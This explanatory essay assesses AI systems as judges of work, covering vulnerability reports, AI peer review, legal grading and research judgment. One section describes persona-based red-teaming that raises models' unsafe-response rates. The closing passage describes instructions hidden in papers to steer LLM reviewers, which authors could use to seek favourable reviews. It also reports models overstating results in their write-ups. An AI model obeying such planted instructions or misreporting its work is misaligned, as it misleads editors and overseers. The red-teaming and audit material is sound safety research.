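VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure. It points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while the number marked fixed rose by 15, and that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But attacks could be rare because the flaws were unimportant or because maintainers fixed them in time. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes.

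The figure of 217 undercounts the fixes. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. According to KIberblick, this total includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report, while the 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed". The dashboard's total was 421 in September, so it grew by 208 in the period for which VulnCheck counted 15. More than half of the reports had also been in the ledger only since early September, which left little time to fix them.

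Even 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported, and human attention seems to be the main constraint. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it is limited by how fast people can validate findings. It had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by October. KIberblick's small scanning service checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This is promising for careful checking, but the figures come from the service's own operator and cover only 15 projects.

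### Real bugs and important ones

There is now little doubt that models are good at finding security flaws. Anthropic reports that on CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, models found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 ledger findings they reviewed.

VulnCheck doubts that last figure because the ledger contains so many duplicates and withdrawals. But a duplicate is a real bug that somebody else also found, and Anthropic counts it as valid. The company also counts real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. The 94.2% therefore measures whether the bugs exist. In curl's November batch, a similar share of reports identified a real problem (41 of 45, or 91%), but only five (11%) met the maintainers' standard for a vulnerability.

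In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for findings in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude therefore rated at least 40% of the findings higher than the maintainers did.

Some of this gap may come from how Anthropic selects flaws to report. It prioritizes flaws rated critical or high, so those that Claude overrated were probably more likely to reach a maintainer than those it underrated. Garrity suspects that Claude worked from a generic prompt and that a specialist's instructions might produce better ratings. Claude's ratings aren't always inflated. In the curl batch, the scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low and one medium, though it mistakenly classified ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

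Stenberg's posts describe two typical threat-modelling errors. One is reporting behaviour that the documentation already warns about. The other is reporting a problem that requires settings no real application would combine, or a failure so obvious that any programmer using curl would notice it immediately. In both cases the demonstration works, but the report is wrong about who could be harmed.

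Human bug hunters make these mistakes too. Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate a problem, and adds in *ignore the slop* that people are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. A model that overrates its findings may therefore simulate the people who look for flaws fairly faithfully, but not the people who have to fix them. The maintainers aren't neutral judges either, because every vulnerability they accept means more work. Curl, for example, raised its threshold while its team was overloaded.

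Researchers could use curl's public verdicts to test whether a model can learn the maintainers' standard. They could give it the project's documentation and earlier rulings, then ask it to sort the 45 November findings. It would have to score above 80%, which it could get by calling every finding an ordinary bug.

### Red-teaming with simulated people

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately probing it for failures before others find them. Skilled human testers are expensive, and long exposure to harmful material can distress them, so developers often have another model do the probing. One concern is that such a model will keep trying the same few things. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) proposed giving it personas, either of expert red-teamers or of ordinary users. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tested the method at greater length:

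1. The researchers take a seed, a request from a published test set that a safe system should decline.
2. They write a persona, or have a model generate one to suit the seed. A judge model scores the new persona's suitability from 0 to 1, and it replaces the current one if it scores at least as high.
3. A model rewrites the seed as that person might put it, which produces the test case.
4. The system under test responds.
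5. A grader model labels the response safe or unsafe.

The success rate is the share of test cases that draw an unsafe response. Variety is measured by

diversity = 1 − average word overlap between test cases

The table gives averages over six target models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline is an existing automated method without personas.

| Personas | Success rate | Diversity |
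|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Two fixed experts | about 21% and 25.7% | 0.553 and 0.580 |
| Two fixed ordinary users | 14.3% and 13.3% | 0.565 and 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated experts found more failures than the baseline and used more varied wording. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's everyday details mainly add variety, while an explicit motive mainly raises the success rate. That seems plausible, but the two types of persona differed in several other ways, and the researchers wrote only two fixed personas of each type.

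A more basic limitation of the diversity score is that it goes up when test cases share fewer words, so two cases that probe the same weakness in different vocabularies count as varied. A model playing a political strategist will use different words than when it plays a yoga instructor, even if it tries the same attack in both roles. A better measure would count the distinct kinds of failure each persona uncovered.

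Stereotypes can enter at almost every step. The persona itself may be a caricature, and the model that rewrites the seed may reduce a detailed persona to a few typical phrases. The judge model favours personas whose background fits the topic, which could screen out people who seem unlikely to ask about it. The grader may also miss harm that only a specialist would recognize, such as a plausible but dangerous dose. In this study GPT-4o both wrote the test cases and graded the responses, so a gap in its knowledge could affect both. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be fairly stereotypical and fall far short of the breadth of real experience.

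They also built a tool that lets people write the personas, and tried it with 11 practitioners who test AI systems for a living. Ten wrote a persona based on themselves. These personas usually included hobbies and background, while the characters they invented had more expertise and skills. Some practitioners were less willing to pursue harmful topics in the first person. All 11 were surprised by test cases the tool produced from their own personas. Some of these test cases were unrealistic, but the practitioners still found them useful for coming up with new ideas.

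This is modest evidence that the tool helps. Each participant spent about 10 minutes working by hand, then 10 minutes with a tool based on fixed categories, and finally 30 minutes with personas. Practice and extra time could therefore explain some of the improvement. The participants were also experts in testing AI, which doesn't qualify them to judge whether a simulated nurse asks what a real nurse would ask.

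### How much a clean result proves

A stereotyped tester can still find real failures. For example, a dangerous answer to a caricature of a nurse is a real failure if the system gives it again when someone else repeats the question.

A clean result is different, because its value depends on how likely the tests were to detect a flaw. If p is the chance of a serious flaw before testing and d is the chance that the tests would reveal it, then

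chance of a flaw after a clean result = p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI assistant for its infusion pumps has a serious flaw. A clean test result lowers that chance to about 5% if the tests would detect the flaw 95% of the time, but only to about 41% if they would detect it 30% of the time.

Simulated nurses could easily produce the lower figure. They might write full sentences with correct drug names and units, while real nurses at the end of a shift abbreviate, mistype and leave things out. If the assistant fails only on abbreviations, ten thousand more questions without them will not reveal the failure. Using several models to simulate nurses may not help much either if their simulated nurses all write the same way.

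Curl provides a possible example of misplaced reassurance. The Mythos report in May found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, a common and often serious class of flaw, and described this as consistent with curl's status as one of the most heavily audited programs of its kind. The serious flaw that the Anthropic researcher reported in September belonged to that class. Stenberg's account doesn't say when the bug entered the code, so it may not have been there during the May scan. Even so, curl's reputation was not a good reason to expect that no such flaws remained.

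One way to estimate d is to plant flaws and count how many the tester finds. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, inserted flaws into curl and other programs for AI systems to find. Stenberg examined the ones in curl and thought they were rather straightforward. A tester that found all of them could still miss subtler flaws, so this method gives a useful estimate of d only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

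## AI reviewers of research and professional work

Journals, conferences and examiners have begun to use language models to judge, as curl's maintainers do, whether a piece of work is sound and whether it matters. Suppose a hospital submits a paper on its infusion pumps titled "New pump unsafe". A reviewer would ask whether the wards with the new pump were comparable to the other wards (validity), whether someone had already reported the fault (novelty), and whether enough hospitals use the pump for the result to matter (importance). The reviewer would also ask whether data from one hospital can support so broad a title (proportion between claim and evidence).

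The paper itself contains much of what a reviewer needs to judge its validity and proportion. Judging its novelty and importance depends more on knowing the field, including the unwritten knowledge that Collins found among physicists.

Human reviewers apply the standard for acceptance inconsistently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement with the final decision is therefore a poor test of an AI reviewer, and it is more informative to assess the reviewer's individual criticisms.

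### Helping human reviewers

At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a model commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews to receive feedback on vague criticism, questions the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). Reviewers, who could ignore the feedback, updated 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

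Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. Those cases came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. Selecting a review for feedback lengthened it by only 14 words on average, and acceptance rates did not change significantly. The system also rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage. The experiment is good evidence that a model can spot vague criticism, but it hardly tested whether a model can judge research.

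At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on using language models and others to a policy that allowed models for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for critique (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

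Many reviewers broke the rules, however. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model. A program that detects AI-written text classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of only 13 points. If the policy changed the behaviour of just 13% of reviewers, then

effect on those reviewers = average effect ÷ 0.13

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect extended to 0.07 points, so the trial could have missed an effect of about half a point on the reviewers who changed their behaviour. However, the detector is imperfect, and the survey suggests a much larger difference in use. If the survey is right, any missed effect on those reviewers would have to be smaller. Neither of the two policies the trial compared allowed a model to judge the paper.

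### A review for every paper

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave all 22,977 papers in its 2026 main review an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and did not include a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The system cost less than a dollar per paper and finished within a day.

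In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews led most on identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61). Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. Of the committee members who responded, 49.4% said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

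The comparison may be biased in favour of the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and authors may be harsher raters in general. Human reviewers also gave scores that could lead to a paper's rejection, which may have affected how authors rated their comments. But authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the mix of respondents can't explain the whole result.

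Biswas and colleagues also had one model insert 783 errors into published papers and another judge whether each review had found the error in its paper. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem and contribution) | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
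| Evaluation | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The significance stage caught 53.3% of the significance errors, but the final review included fewer. The system therefore left out some of the problems it had found, which fits the respondents' complaint that it was bad at ranking issues by importance.

Biswas and colleagues had no human reviewers read the altered papers. Human reviewers might have done badly, since Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The AAAI test also lacks a rate of false alarms, without which a high detection rate is hard to use. Suppose 5% of submissions contain a fatal error, and a system flags 64% of those but also 10% of sound papers. Then

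share of flagged papers with a fatal error = (0.05 × 0.64) ÷ (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 25%

An editor who trusted the flags would be wrong about three papers in four.

### Judging each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured false alarms directly by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

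| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on the combined measure, although its criticisms were more often wrong. The set-up helped it in two ways. The researchers told the models, but not the human reviewers, to support every criticism with quotations. They also limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. This limit helped because a reviewer who can list only five problems will leave out the trivial ones, although the researchers call it a stricter bar for AI. The top-rated humans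 made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests and GPT-5.2 made 259, so an author would have received about twice as many useful comments from the human, along with more minor ones.

When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time. Several newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2. The scientists found significance the hardest quality to agree on. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time and on its significance 59.9% of the time.

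Many of the models' incorrect criticisms came from a lack of knowledge about a subfield's methodological conventions. Such criticisms fail to apply the subfield's standards of evidence but can look rigorous to an outsider. For example, a model might criticise a paper for omitting a control experiment that specialists consider unnecessary. Other errors came from losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or from overstating minor issues.

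### Novelty and importance

Human and AI reviewers also emphasize different things. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that human reviewers criticized novelty more heavily than models did. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. The models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviews more often criticized computing costs. The models also used a narrower range of ratings, and none reproduced the humans' distinction between papers accepted as posters and the more select group chosen for talks. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which drew on a collection of more than 11,000 ICLR submissions, also found systematic differences in the kinds of criticism that humans and models make.

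A model can point out a missing baseline without understanding much of the work, because the omission is visible from the paper and the criticism applies to almost any machine-learning submission. Judging whether an idea is new, however, requires knowing what others have already done. Participants in the AAAI pilot complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

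AI reviewers are not always at fault when they criticize novelty less often than human reviewers do. Thakkar and colleagues list "not novel" among the vague criticisms that authors resent, and some human reviewers may write it because it is easy. To find out who judges novelty better, researchers could mix original papers with papers whose main idea had already appeared elsewhere, and see which reviewers could name the earlier work.

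### Why three AI reviewers are not three opinions

Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

The sevenfold gap is partly an effect of length, because a shared point makes up a larger fraction of the possible pairs when reviews are short. A rough correction is

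matches per criticism = share of pairs that match × number of criticisms in the other review

AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average, which gives about 0.9 matches per criticism (0.21 × 4.2). Human reviews contained 8.8, which gives about 0.3 (0.03 × 8.8). A second AI reviewer would therefore mostly repeat the first, while a second human would mostly raise new criticisms.

The study's coverage figures point the same way. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human reviewers' criticisms. If three models each had that chance independently, together they would raise

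1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 61%

They raised 46.3%, almost exactly what two independent models would raise. Shared habits may not explain the whole shortfall, because some criticisms are easier to find than others, which would lower the total even for unrelated reviewers.

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is more useful than replacing the panel with models. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. An AI reviewer overlapped with a human only slightly more than two humans did with each other. Replacing all three humans with models would change the feedback a great deal. The three models together covered 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans commented on, but made fewer than half of the same criticisms.

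### What a rubric supplies

Professional work such as legal opinions rarely gets several reviewers, and developers who test models on it need thousands of grades. They often use an LLM judge, a model that grades the work, with a rubric written by experts:

score = points awarded ÷ points available

The wording of a rubric determines how much of the expert's judgment the model has to supply. Suppose a rubric for assessments of the infusion-pump report gives points for "notes that intensive-care wards received the new pump first". An expert has already found the flaw, and the model only has to check whether the answer mentions it. If the criterion is instead "weighs the evidence soundly", the model has to find the flaw itself. A model could do very well with the first rubric and badly with the second, so its agreement with experts depends partly on how the rubric is worded.

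A detailed rubric may give no credit for a good argument that its writer did not foresee, in which case an expert grader would have to override the rubric.

### Three tests in law

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts grade 50 answers to Swiss law-exam questions from 0 to 10. Their AI judge used the lowest of the grades given by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. It passed the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model agrees with the remaining experts at least as well as the expert it would replace, without any allowance for being cheaper. For each expert replaced, the judge's grade was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers.

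Experts supplied much of the grading standard. Law professors wrote the reference answers, and two authors with doctoral-level legal training refined the grading instructions until a model's grades satisfied them. The result is good evidence that models can compare an answer with an expert's solution, but much weaker evidence that they could grade a question no expert had answered. Like the earlier comparison with the oncologists' consensus, this one also favours a grader with little random error, because the experts' own grades differed by almost two points on average.

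The test in German law gave a less reassuring result. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers graded 45 case solutions, and each solution received three blind reviews. Reviewers scored the solutions out of 100 on ten criteria, such as whether the solution found the right legal rule and tied each element of it to the facts. On human-written solutions, two of the six model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed by winning against three of the five reviewers. All six did worse on model-written solutions, where GPT-5.4-mini won against none.

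Both the pass and the failure are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of wins ran from 15% to 95%, and with only 15 model-written solutions, the test is hard for any judge to pass. But the judge's correlation with the human grades was also lower for model-written solutions (0.64) than for students' solutions (0.76), which is a concern for anyone who validates a judge on students' work and then uses it to grade models.

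In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote a judgment as part of an exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o had the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o | Committee, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) |
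|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o and the committee differed most on the use of law and the analysis of facts. They nearly agreed on style and language for the two stronger models. The committee found that the judgments looked convincing at first glance, then noticed that they cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions. The rubric required GPT-4o to check the law, but it apparently rewarded the appearance of legal argument. GPT-4o is now an old model and the test had only three scripts, so current models may judge much better.

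*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three language models then compared its reasoning with the court's. The table shows how much the members of each group agreed with one another, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

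| Criterion | Law students with one another | Model judges with one another |
|---|---|---|
| How fully the answer carries out each legal step | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On the first criterion, the judges correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

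The students' low agreement weakens that conclusion. They were usually within one point of each other on the five-point scale, but nearly all their ratings were high, which left little real variation to agree about. Even a perfect judge could not correlate strongly with such ratings. If r is the agreement between individual raters, a standard approximation for the average of three is

highest expected correlation = √(3r ÷ (1 + 2r))

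With r at 0.09, the limit is about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is much closer to this limit than to 1. The judges may share a bias, as the researchers think, or they may apply the instructions more consistently than the students did. A larger panel of experienced human rights lawyers, grading answers that ranged from poor to excellent, could distinguish these explanations.

In the same study, the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether it correctly predicted the court's decision (a correlation of 0.08). Its predictions were right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. Grading only its predictions would therefore have given very little information about the quality of its legal reasoning.

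### Research judgment in machine learning

Having models do research is another way to test whether they have absorbed a field's standards. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended machine-learning tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. The study included 24 human experts, and Opus used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as their best attempt on each task.

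In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

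These findings are compatible because choosing a good next experiment and reporting its result without overstating it are different skills. Researchers find out quickly when an experiment fails, but an inflated conclusion goes uncorrected until someone compares it with the data. Two rejected projects are too few to estimate how often agents fall short, and human researchers overstate results too. Still, a model that exaggerates its own findings may also miss exaggeration in other people's work. Researchers could test this by giving it papers with accurate and inflated versions of the same conclusion.

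### Delegating checks and auditing them

The safest checks to delegate are ones a person can verify quickly. A model can point to an equation that doesn't follow, a number in the text that differs from the table, a missing baseline or a vague sentence in a review, and the author or editor can then check the passage. Each wrong flag wastes a few minutes, which is tolerable if there aren't too many. Verdicts on novelty and importance are harder to verify and are where AI reviewers have looked weakest, so editors should make those decisions themselves and treat the model's comments as suggestions.

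Conferences that want a wider range of criticism should add a person from a different specialty before adding a third model. When several models agree that a paper is flawed, an editor should read their reasons, because the agreement may come from a shared misunderstanding of the subfield.

An audit should use the same kind of work that the AI reviewer will handle, including model-written work if it will see any:

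1. Have experts independently judge enough work for the annotator test, without seeing the AI's comments. Report how often they agree with one another on each criterion.
2. Include weak, average and excellent work, so that agreement means more than giving everything a high mark.
3. Plant errors in some papers and leave others unchanged, then count both the errors found and the false alarms.
4. Include a crossed set of polished and clumsy papers, like the one described earlier.
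5. Run the judge with and without the rubric and reference answer, to see how much of the standard they supply.
6. Repeat the audit when the model, the instructions or the type of work changes.

The audit should also include papers with hidden instructions. To catch reviewers who used language models despite its ban, ICML hid instructions in the submitted files for any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. The phrases appeared in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. An author could use the same method to ask for a favourable review.
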